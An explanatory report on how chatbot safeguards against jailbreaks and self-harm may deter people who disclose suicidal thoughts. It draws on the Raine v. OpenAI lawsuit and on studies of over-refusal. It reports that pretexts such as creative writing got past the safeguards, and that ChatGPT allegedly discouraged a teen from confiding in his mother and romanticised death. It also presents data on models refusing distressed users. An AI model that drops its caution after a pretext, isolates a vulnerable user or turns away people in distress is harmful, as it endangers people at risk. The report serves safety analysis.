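# When treating mental health talk as a jailbreak deters help seeking

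## The claim and the steps it depends on

Many people talk about their mental health with general-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Some of those conversations include suicidal ideation, which ranges from a passive wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Chatbots also receive jailbreaks, which are messages written to get help that their safety rules forbid. Some jailbreaks borrow the language of distress or therapy, so developers have built defences that treat this language with caution. Those defences may also turn away people who are telling the truth, some of whom may then stop telling anyone.

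Suppose a user types this into a chatbot:

> My therapist suggested I write about the suicidal thoughts I've been having and bring it to our next session. I've done the easy parts. I'm stuck on the night in March when I had a plan. Can you help me write that bit so it's honest?

A disclosure is when someone tells a person or a system about their own distress, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or abuse. Taken at face value, this message is a disclosure from someone who has had suicidal thoughts with a plan, sees a therapist, and wants help with a writing exercise. A decent reply would probably ask how the person is doing now and what they remember of that night, then help with the writing.

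The same four sentences could disguise an attempt to get information about suicide methods. Nobody can check that the therapist exists. A request for honesty about a suicide plan is also a request for detail, and the dangerous detail is the method. A user who had asked about methods directly without success might try this next, and then ask for a more realistic draft.

A message can also be both a disclosure and a jailbreak, because the first depends on whether the writer is telling the truth about themselves and the second on what they want from the model. The writer may really have the therapist and the thoughts they describe, and still want the method. A system that sorts messages into honest ones and attacks has no category for this person, who may be in more danger than anyone else who sends the same message.

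Indirect wording doesn't show whether a user is seeking help or attempting a jailbreak either. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with questions about a suicidal "friend", because adolescents often invent a friend when they want advice about themselves. This protects them from judgement and lets them see how the listener reacts. When Anthropic tests Claude on suicide and self-harm, it puts fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress in a separate "ambiguous" group, and says that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous".

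### Who confides in a chatbot, and why

Estimates of how many people use AI for mental health support vary widely. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported in November that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among those with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which gives a share of all US adults rather than only AI users, reports that one in ten use chatbots for emotional support.

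Estimates for young people vary just as widely. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) gives a figure of 19.2% for Americans aged 12 to 21, up from 13.1% a year earlier, while Sandle's *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (2026) gives nearly 3% for adolescents surveyed in England. Differences in the survey questions probably explain part of the gap. RAND counted anyone who had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which could mean after a bad day at school or during a crisis.

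In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites that estimate alongside a figure of some 800 million weekly users, which together imply about 1.2 million people.

Ajmani and colleagues also asked people why they turn to AI systems during a mental health crisis. They recruited 53 US adults who had done so, through the nonprofit Mental Health America, and had them write about one memorable instance from start to finish. They then interviewed 16 experts, six of them clinicians and the rest mostly advocates for particular communities. Of the 53 respondents, 33% had feared that the people around them would judge them, 32% could not reach a professional or a friend at the time (including some who had a regular therapist), and 26% did not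 want to burden anyone. One respondent was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived somewhere homophobic. Only four respondents described active suicidal ideation as the trigger. Conflict with someone close was much more common, and it often ruled out the person they would otherwise have called.

The researchers treat all of this as help seeking, meaning any attempt to get support for a mental health problem, whether from a clinician, a friend, a crisis line or a chatbot. Their data give some support for this. After the conversation, 20% of respondents sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative, and 22% tried a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. But everyone in the sample had used AI in a crisis, and 79% were satisfied with how it went, so people who met a refusal and gave up are probably missing. This makes the study weak evidence about how often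 these conversations go well, though it is still good evidence about motives.

Someone who chose a chatbot because they feared judgement is likely to be quick to notice judgement in its reply.

### What can act on the message

The message about the therapist may first go through a safety classifier, a program that labels messages or replies as risky. The label is called a flag, whatever the system does next. OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that scores a text between 0 and 1 in several categories of harm, and advises them to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which covers the OpenAI models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service, describes automatic blocking. If a prompt scores above the configured severity, the request fails with an error code and no reply comes back. The app's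 developer decides what the user sees when this happens.

If the message gets through, the model's training shapes the reply. A model refuses when it declines to engage, either openly or by changing the subject. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language. It has since trained them to answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest. A model trained this way could respond to the invented message by helping with the fear and the morning after while keeping the method vague.

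According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), ChatGPT now considers earlier signs of distress in the same conversation and, in rare high-risk cases, short "safety summaries" of previous conversations. So two people could send the same message and get different replies because of what one of them wrote last week.

Another classifier may then check the reply. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers judge to violate the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and for people who have not logged in. It warns developers that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so a kind, careful reply about suicide could be flagged because it discusses suicide.

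The last step is human review of the conversation or the whole account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who look at flagged activity in context and decide whether to dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. For self-harm, if a user has named a trusted contact and the monitoring system detects a serious concern, OpenAI tells the user that it may notify that person, and a small team reviews the case before any notice goes out.

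### A jailbreak flag and a self-harm flag

A self-harm flag roughly means that the user or their message may involve someone getting hurt, while a jailbreak flag means that the user is trying to get around the rules.

Microsoft uses separate classifiers for self-harm and jailbreaks. The self-harm classifier grades text as safe, low, medium or high. The jailbreak classifier gives a yes or no answer, and detects prompts "designed to provoke" a model into behaviour its developers trained it to avoid, from elaborate roleplay to "subtle subversion of the safety objective". OpenAI's classifier for developers has no jailbreak label. It has three self-harm labels, one for content that promotes or depicts self-harm, one for a speaker who expresses intent, and one for instructions. The message about the night in March might or might not get the intent label, since the plan is in the past. A reply that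 supplied a method would get the instructions label.

The responses to these labels differ more than the labels themselves. When Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags a conversation on Claude.ai, a banner appears with links to helplines. This is a crisis referral, which means directing a user to a crisis line, emergency service or professional. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, that the user can dismiss it, and that using or ignoring the resources does not affect the account. Anthropic also designs Claude to stay supportive in the conversation.

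A suspected jailbreak can lead to enforcement. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit attempts to circumvent its safeguards, and Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its rules. Bans are common, and some are mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those totals cover every kind of violation and don't measure how many users were in distress.

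An honest person whose message is wrongly labeled a jailbreak can get an accusation instead of an offer of help. But even the correct label doesn't guarantee a gentle reply. On Azure, a high enough self-harm score can produce the same bare error as a jailbreak flag. Anyone judging a safeguard therefore has to check what the user sees, not just the name of the flag.

### Five steps from a flag to lost help

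The claim that these defences deter help seeking is a chain, and each link could fail separately:

1. A safeguard flags honest distress.
2. The flag changes the reply.
3. The user takes the changed reply as rejection or danger.
4. The user discloses less afterwards.
5. The user loses help as a result.

If $N$ people disclose honestly, and $p_k$ is the share of those reaching the previous step who go on to step $k$, then $N p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5$ people lose help this way. If $N$ is the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week from OpenAI's estimate and every share is one half, about 37,500 people a week would lose help. If every share is one fifth, about 380 would. Both sets of shares are made up, but they show that guesses that sound equally reasonable can give results that differ a hundredfold, which is a good reason to measure each step separately.

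A self-harm classifier is meant to flag honest distress. Anthropic built its classifier to catch suicidal ideation, fiction that centres on suicide, and even requests for advice on helping someone else, so the invented message should trigger the banner. The problem is when honest distress triggers a jailbreak flag or a hard block. How many flags are wrong depends partly on the base rate, or how common the risk is among everyone tested.

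Overall refusal rates are a poor measure of how often a system refuses mental health conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports an anti-jailbreak system with a refusal rate of only 0.05% on production traffic. But if 0.15% of conversations involved suicidal planning, a system could refuse a third of those and nothing else and still score 0.05%. There is no sign that this system does this, but the average could not rule it out.

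Anthropic's banner can appear without changing Claude's reply. But in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, one that reasons before it answers. That changes the reply and may well improve it. The harmful change is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless message because it resembles a harmful one. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude 4.5 models, now about a year old, the models refused at most 0.075% of benign requests. However, those requests concerned topics such as suicide prevention research, and they are very different from a message in which a frightened person describes a plan. In longer test conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, but that score does not distinguish refusing too much from sharing too much.

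Testing a model's outputs cannot establish how a user will react to them. Users can react badly even to a referral. None of the 53 people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed reported contacting a helpline afterwards, including those whose chatbot kept recommending one. One of them described growing frustration at the repeated suggestion and eventually just went to sleep.

A user who discloses less may tell only this chatbot less, or may tell everyone less. Someone who closes the app and phones a sister has lost little. Concealment, which means withholding or playing down suicidal thoughts when asked or when there is a chance to mention them, is more worrying when it extends to other people. It can also begin inside the app. Microsoft advises developers whose prompt triggers the filter to "modify the prompt and try again". For a person in distress, that means describing the problem less plainly,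 perhaps as a story about a friend, which may look more like a jailbreak than the original message did.

How much help a user loses depends on what would otherwise have happened. If the chatbot would have given poor advice, a user who stops talking to it may be no worse off. A safeguard also does good when it withholds a self-harm method from someone who would have used it, or shows a crisis line number to someone who then calls. The formula counts only losses, so a designer also needs to estimate these gains.

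### People whom no classifier ever flagged

People who have never been flagged can also decide never to bring up suicide with a chatbot, because they have heard that chatbots monitor those conversations or report people.

Companies publish their safeguards and journalists write about them, often after a death. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) appeared a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. At that time, OpenAI might report imminent threats against other people to the police, but it did not report cases of self-harm, for privacy reasons. A reader could easily remember the mention of police and forget that self-harm was excluded. The company has since added notices to parents and trusted contacts, so a cautious user now has more rules to remember.

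Better classifiers would do little about this route. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would deter people who dislike the idea of monitoring or have heard something false about it. This route also exposes far more people, since it includes everyone who might have confided in a chatbot as well as those who did. Some users might instead be more likely to speak up because they hope someone will step in.

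Evidence that people are deterred is hard to find, because a company's logs don't include messages that people decided not to send. Other people may not notice that someone held back, either. RAND found that 63% of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one about it.

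## Why developers distrust emotional and therapeutic explanations

A chatbot can't check the reasons people give for a request, and false reasons sometimes get past its safeguards. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* describes experiments in which changing the stated purpose of a request defeated the self-harm safeguards of several chatbots. The researchers had expressed distress earlier, so the conversation already contained reason to doubt the new purpose.

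A common objection to withholding information about self-harm is that anyone can find it elsewhere. Cansu Canca, one of the researchers, replies that self-harm can be impulsive, so even a delay is useful.

Suspicion can be justified even if most explanations are true. Let $p$ be the probability that a user would act on dangerous information, $H$ the harm if they did, and $B$ the benefit of the information to a user who would not. Withholding it is better when $pH > (1-p)B$. If $H$ is 10,000 times $B$, withholding is better once $p$ passes about one in 10,000. That ratio is invented, but $B$ is small for most honest users. The person writing about the night in March, for instance, loses very little if the method stays vague.

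Some of the people who ask a chatbot about suicide will kill themselves. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* reports an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that as many as 1,500 people a week might discuss suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. The estimate appears to be based on population figures rather than a count from chat logs. About 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or nearly 14,000 a week, and ChatGPT's 700 million users were then roughly a twelfth of the world's population, so a proportional share would be about 1,200 deaths a week. Even if all 1,500 were among the 1.2 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, they would be one in 800 of that group.

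One in 800 is far above the one in 10,000 in the example, which is a strong argument for withholding methods but a much weaker one for refusing to talk. Refusing deprives the other 799 of something they may badly need, and it may not help the one.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The fullest public account of his conversations with ChatGPT is the *First Amended Complaint* by Edelson PC, the family's lawyers, who wrote it to win the case and chose which messages to quote.

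The family alleges that ChatGPT sometimes responded to Adam's requests for dangerous information with crisis resources, but then answered if he gave a harmless-sounding reason. In the exchange they quote, the reason was creative writing. By their account, ChatGPT gave him the idea, having just offered to help if he was asking as a writer and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. The lawyers say this taught him how to get around the safeguard. A more charitable reading is that the model asked what he wanted and accepted his answer. That would have been fine with an actual novelist, but Adam had already told it about his suicidal thoughts.

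The family also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged his messages for self-harm. Edelson PC counts 377 flagged messages, of which 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. They rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". If these figures are right, detection mostly worked, and the failure was in what OpenAI had arranged to happen after a message was flagged.

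The two sides of the dispute roughly agree that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to keep talking, but they disagree about why. The family says that ChatGPT originally refused outright when users asked about self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give them space "to feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. They believe OpenAI made the change to increase engagement. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* relays a different explanation from a member of OpenAI's safety team, who told the New York Times that users find it jarring when a chatbot cuts them off.

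According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025), the parents asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages and refuse inquiries about self-harm methods. They also asked that ChatGPT automatically end conversations that turn to methods of self-harm or suicide. Ending the conversation goes further than withholding a method, because it could also cut off someone who has just disclosed a plan.

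### What OpenAI admitted and what it changed

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement conceding that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also said it had failed to block some content, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

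OpenAI said it was adjusting the classifier's thresholds so that protections would trigger when they should, strengthening safeguards in long conversations, and researching ways to make them work across chats. GPT-5, which had become the default model that month, gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, the model named in the lawsuit. Carrier Management reports that OpenAI then added controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress.

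Adjusting a threshold to catch more dangerous messages will usually flag more harmless ones too. It would also have done little about the failure the Raines describe, since a more sensitive classifier would have added to the 377 flags already there. The weakness in long conversations seems more relevant to their case. It also affects the people who rely most on a chatbot, because they are the ones who have long conversations.

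### The defence and the family's reply

When OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025, its lawyers said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). They also said he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and had told it about reaching out to people who ignored him. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's argument that he misused the product by repeatedly disguising his intentions to get past the warnings.

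Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management, he objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

A hundred referrals is a substantial number, but it is consistent with the family's account. In their complaint, they acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources, but say it carried on regardless. They also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, which would make roughly one referral for every twelve mentions. The count shows that a safeguard kept triggering, but it can't show that the referrals helped or that the replies around them were safe.

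Outsiders can't settle much of this, because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT about repeated cries for help to people he trusted, while the complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that nobody else knew of his suicide attempts. Both may be true, since a teenager could easily have hinted to several people without telling any of them about the attempts.

### Where the case stands

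In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (February 3, 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused all of the cases until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases and in August approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs.

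By December 1 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families can't rely on strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, from the same day, describes families still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. The accounts of Adam's conversations therefore remain allegations and denials.

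A newer case is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, months after OpenAI announced its changes. His family alleges that he discussed Stoic philosophy with ChatGPT, openly expressed suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself, and that ChatGPT romanticised death in reply. Their account does not describe him giving a false explanation for his questions, so if it is accurate, better detection of false explanations would not have helped him.

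State governments are suing as well. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October, after Florida filed one in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and one of their examples is that users can easily get around some guardrails.

Adam's parents found the conversations because they searched his devices after he died. If a chatbot turns someone away and that person later dies, the log may contain only one refusal, and the family has little reason to connect it to the death. A company that worries only about lawsuits will therefore worry much more about believing a false explanation than about rejecting a true one. The worry may still be justified, but the number of lawsuits of each kind is a bad guide to how often each mistake happens.

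### Restricting people who seem vulnerable

In September 2025, OpenAI suggested a rule aimed at cases like Adam's. According to ConsumerAffairs, it would block underage or vulnerable users who disguise requests as research or fiction to get past restrictions. Altman said some limits on freedom may be justified for "fragile" users.

A user's stated purpose should change a model's estimate of risk, but the model should still take the earlier conversation into account. Suppose that, given everything said so far, the odds are 9 to 1 that the user is at risk. The user then says that the question is for a story. If people who are not at risk say this three times as often as people who are, the odds fall to 3 to 1, which still leaves a 75% chance that the user is at risk. If a stranger with starting odds of 1 to 999 says the same thing, the odds fall to about 1 to 3,000. These numbers are made up,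 but they show why a model should sometimes believe an explanation from one person and doubt the same explanation from another.

A developer can get a user's age from an account setting or an identity check, but information about suicidal thoughts comes mostly from what the user tells the chatbot. Under the suggested rule, if two people asked ChatGPT for help with a short story about a suicidal narrator, it might refuse the one who had confided in it the month before. That person could reasonably conclude that confiding was a mistake. Next time they might say nothing or open a new account, and the developer would lose the information the rule depends on.

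The harm depends on what the rule blocks. If it blocks only suicide methods, an honest writer loses little. A developer could go further and withhold methods from everyone, whatever their history, so that disclosure would carry no penalty. The few people with a professional need for the detail, such as some researchers, would then have to get it elsewhere. If the rule instead blocks all stories and research questions about suicide, it takes away a way of talking about suicidal thoughts from the people most likely to need one.

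### When the same person is at risk and evading

OpenAI's defence in Raine requires Adam to have been both a vulnerable child and a user who broke the rules, though much of the argument over the case treats him as one or the other. The company's lawyers say that he had a long history of suicidal thoughts and that he worked around the safeguards.

The family's timeline supports the same conclusion. By their account, Adam asked ChatGPT on March 10, 2025, whether it would consider him suicidal, and described his thoughts and his fear of acting on them. Around March 21 he gave the creative-writing explanation. The next day he told ChatGPT about a suicide attempt. Within two weeks he had disclosed his risk, disguised it and disclosed it again, so neither "honest" nor "adversarial" would have described him throughout.

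He also seems to have wanted someone to stop him. In late March he told ChatGPT he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and intervene. The complaint quotes ChatGPT asking him not to, and suggesting they make the chat the first place where someone really saw him. It had also told him it was wise not to open up to his mother for now. However a court interprets these exchanges, they are hard to reconcile with the idea of an attacker who wanted only information.

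People can also have less alarming reasons for getting around a safeguard. Someone who was given a hotline number before the system changed the subject may reword their message to keep talking. A novelist may do it out of irritation. Evasion is much stronger evidence of what a user wants from the system than of how much danger they are in.

It would help to judge separately how much danger the person is in and whether the request would produce something the model should withhold. A suspicious explanation is a good reason to withhold a method. When it follows a disclosure, it is also a reason to worry more about the person, so it should never end the concern that the disclosure raised. According to his family, ChatGPT made roughly this mistake with Adam when it offered him crisis resources but became less cautious after he gave a different purpose for his request. Responding to the evasion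 with an accusation or a ban would have been a different mistake, because it would have protected the information but lost contact with him.

### Terms that prohibit "suicide" and "self-harm"

OpenAI's misuse defence relies partly on its terms of use. PC Gamer quotes the filing as saying that users must follow usage policies "which prohibit the use of ChatGPT for 'suicide' or 'self-harm'". This could ban only using ChatGPT to plan a suicide or encourage someone else's, or it could ban any discussion of the subject, in which case a person who types that they want to die has broken the rules.

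Some readers have interpreted the agreement broadly. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, which credits NBC News, reports that it forbids using ChatGPT to discuss suicide or self-harm. The article also mentions a ban on access by teenagers without a parent's permission. A 16-year-old who reads it could think that giving their age and describing their thoughts in one message would break two rules.

The narrow reading makes more sense. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to support people who write that they want to hurt themselves, which would be strange if users were not allowed to send such messages. The training also makes the defence harder, because in product liability law, misuse generally helps a manufacturer only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had been training its models for such conversations for years.

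Still, even under the narrow reading, a message can be both a disclosure and a breach. A person who says they plan to kill themselves and asks how to do it is using ChatGPT for suicide on any reading, and is also making one of the most urgent disclosures a person can make.

The terms contain a second ban that could affect honest people. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that OpenAI forbids users to get around the "protective measures or safety mitigations" on its services. Taken literally, this could apply to someone whose message about last night was blocked and who then described it more vaguely to get a reply. Microsoft advises developers in that situation to change the prompt and try again, which comes close to telling them to do what OpenAI's terms prohibit.

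In Adam's case, OpenAI used these clauses in court after his death. His family alleges that the company did too little while he was alive, not that it punished him for speaking. Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's systems detected how severe the conversations were and did not end them. So the case isn't evidence that OpenAI bans people for disclosing suicidal thoughts. But a user who reads the terms, or a news story about them, can't tell which clauses the company enforces and which it uses only in litigation. For someone who calls a chatbot their lifeline, even a small chance of losing the account could be a good reason to keep quiet.

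Better drafting would remove some of that fear. The terms could prohibit seeking or giving instructions and encouraging others, but state that talking about one's own suicidal thoughts is never a violation. Anthropic already makes a smaller promise, that using or ignoring its helpline banner has no effect on a user's account. A company's lawyers might resist because a clear exception would give up part of the argument that OpenAI is making against the Raines, though not all of it, since the ban on seeking instructions would remain.

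## How models come to refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts

When a person writes that they want to die, some models reply that they can't help, even though the person hasn't asked for anything dangerous. This is easier to explain as a side effect of how developers teach models to refuse than as a deliberate policy, since few developers would choose it.

Safety training shows a model many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. Developers want the model to learn what makes those requests harmful, but it can also learn whatever else they have in common. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for the wording that remains in a harmful training example once the openly harmful words are removed. Suppose the examples included many requests to write a suicide note. Removing the word "suicide" might leave "help me write this so it sounds honest", which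 is close to what the person with the therapist asked for. In the internal representations of the models the researchers examined, harmless requests that were refused were closer to these triggers than harmless requests that were answered.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how training a model to refuse one prompt can spread refusal to other prompts. The effect is larger when the model processes the prompts in similar ways. Toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic stayed similar in this way throughout training. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing even a normal prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

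Suicide disclosures are hard for a model to distinguish from requests for a suicide plan because both use the same words with the same meanings. They differ in what the person wants from the reply. A programmer's question about how to kill a process is easier to handle, because a model can learn that "kill" has a second meaning.

According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), recent remedies for false refusals tend to treat the symptom rather than the cause, and it is still unclear which factors in training produce them. The paper's findings concern over-refusal in general, so they can't establish why a model refuses suicidal people in particular.

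### Eight models and three sets of real posts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested disclosures directly by giving eight models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 social media posts from a self-harm detection dataset, and 243 posts from X with a self-harm label. Any refusals came despite the basic prompt, which told the model to be helpful and empathetic and to respond with kindness.

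Another model, GPT-5-nano, classified the replies. A reply counted as a refusal if it declined to help, referred the person to someone else without engaging with what they had written, or offered only sympathy that would fit almost any post. A reply that gave a crisis line number and also engaged with the person's situation did not count as a refusal.

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 20.9% to 28.4% of posts, depending on the dataset. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models refused at most 2.9% on any dataset. Even at the lowest rate, 0.4%, a chatbot responding to 1.2 million people a week would turn away 4,800 of them.

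GPT-4o-mini refused only through handoffs or generic sympathy, never by stating that it couldn't help, so a developer who searched its logs for phrases like "I can't assist with that" would have missed every refusal.

The researchers also had GPT-5-nano score each reply for risk using 29 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply missed signs of suicide risk, gave wrong information about a resource, affirmed a harmful belief or sounded too certain. A reply counted as risky if any answer was yes, so the label covers some fairly minor lapses. By this measure, between 17.8% and 63.9% of replies to the Reddit posts were risky, mostly because they overlooked or mishandled the person's distress.

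MedGemma-1.5-4B, a Google model built for medical uses, had the highest figure and refused only 0.7% of the same posts. Anyone choosing a model for its low refusal rate would have ranked it near the top.

### A refusal direction built without suicide

To find out why models refuse disclosures, Goel and colleagues looked inside six of the eight. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 255 harmful instructions, did the same for 255 harmless ones, and subtracted:

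$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, $d$, is the refusal direction. It points from where the model tends to represent harmless instructions to where it tends to represent harmful ones. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along $d$. The researchers first removed the five harmful instructions that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so they calculated $d$ without any material about suicide.

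The scores still predicted which disclosures a model would refuse. When a post that Llama-3.1-8B explicitly refused was paired with one it engaged with, the refused post had the higher score 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the dataset (chance is 50%). For Phi-4-mini, the figure was 73% to 90%. Predictions were worse when the researchers included handoffs and generic sympathy, some of which may have a different cause. The result may not hold for every model. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the scores did no better than chance on the self-harm detection posts, though the model had refused only 20 of them. Several other models refused too few posts to test.

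When Phi-4-mini or Llama-3.1-8B refused a suicidal person, its internal state tended to resemble its state when it refuses to help with a crime. This suggests that the refusals come at least partly from a general tendency to refuse rather than from a separate rule about suicide.

The experiment doesn't prove that the models mistake disclosures for harmful requests. Other research suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a model might represent a post as harmless and refuse it anyway. The researchers kept suicide out of their measurement, but they didn't control what Microsoft and Meta used in training, and either company may have taught its model to refuse many prompts about suicide. The experiment can't show whether the habit of refusing spread from other topics or the model learned it on this topic and stored it in the same place.

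### Fewer refusals, riskier replies

The researchers then suppressed the refusal direction in the two models that refused most. They tested each model on every disclosure it had refused and, where possible, an equal number it had engaged with, so refusal rates started higher than those above. Explicit refusals fell to at most 0.7% in either model. Suppressing a random direction instead made little difference, which is good evidence that the refusal direction helps cause these refusals.

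But the replies got worse. On the Reddit posts, the share of risky replies rose from 44.7% to 71.4% for Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share rose in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and stayed the same in the sixth. The models also became less likely to name the risk of suicide. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies that did so fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. This may be partly because a refusal is short and leaves little room for mistakes, while these models had apparently not learned how to respond when they did engage.

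Suppression would be a bad fix for over-refusal because it also weakens protection against harmful requests. It cut Phi-4-mini's refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 95% to 12%.

A milder approach is to tell the model what kind of message it has received. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues gave all eight models either a label, a response protocol written with clinicians, both or neither. For the Reddit posts, the label listed themes that a classifier had detected, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other two datasets, the label was a statement that human annotators had marked the post as describing self-harm. A product that passes a self-harm flag to its model without instructions on how to respond would do something similar.

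The table gives results for five of the models on the Reddit posts. Each cell shows the percentage of replies that were refusals, then the percentage that were risky.

| Model | Neither | Label only | Protocol only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5 / 49.3 | 18.6 / 59.4 | 10.7 / 5.2 | 0.7 / 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 / 55.5 | 1.2 / 71.8 | 1.4 / 2.6 | 0.1 / 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3 / 39.4 | 1.2 / 56.7 | 0.9 / 3.1 | 0.3 / 2.5 |
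| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 / 63.9 | 0.5 / 62.6 | 0.3 / 5.0 | 0.7 / 3.3 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4 / 17.8 | 0.6 / 18.6 | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.3 / 1.9 |

With the label alone, risk on these posts rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing, but nearly three quarters of its replies were now risky.

A developer who counted only explicit refusals would have thought the label had solved the problem. Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals fell from 9.2% to 1.9%, but handoffs and generic sympathy replaced them, so its total barely changed. On the posts from X, its explicit refusals fell from 19.3% to zero, while its total fell only from 28.4% to 26.7%.

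Labels worked better on the other two datasets, though not consistently. On the posts from X, risky replies fell from 15.7% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-9B but rose from 24.3% to 67.4% for Gemma-3-27B. Gemma-3-27B's replies focused more on distress, but they also began to include irrelevant or unreliable resources and to recommend escalation that the posts did not justify.

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the bad results. Its instruction not to mention the labels explicitly could lead a cautious model to avoid naming the risk at all.

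### What the clinicians' protocol changed

The protocol sets out how the model should respond at three levels of concern. At the crisis level, the model should plainly express concern, acknowledge the person's distress, give emergency and crisis line numbers, encourage them to contact someone they trust, and ask whether they are safe right now. At the elevated level, it should respond to what the person shared, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and perhaps suggest a simple coping step. At the standard level, it should help with the request and not bring up suicide unless the post calls for it. At every level, the protocol forbids the model from claiming that it has contacted anyone or promising confidentiality.

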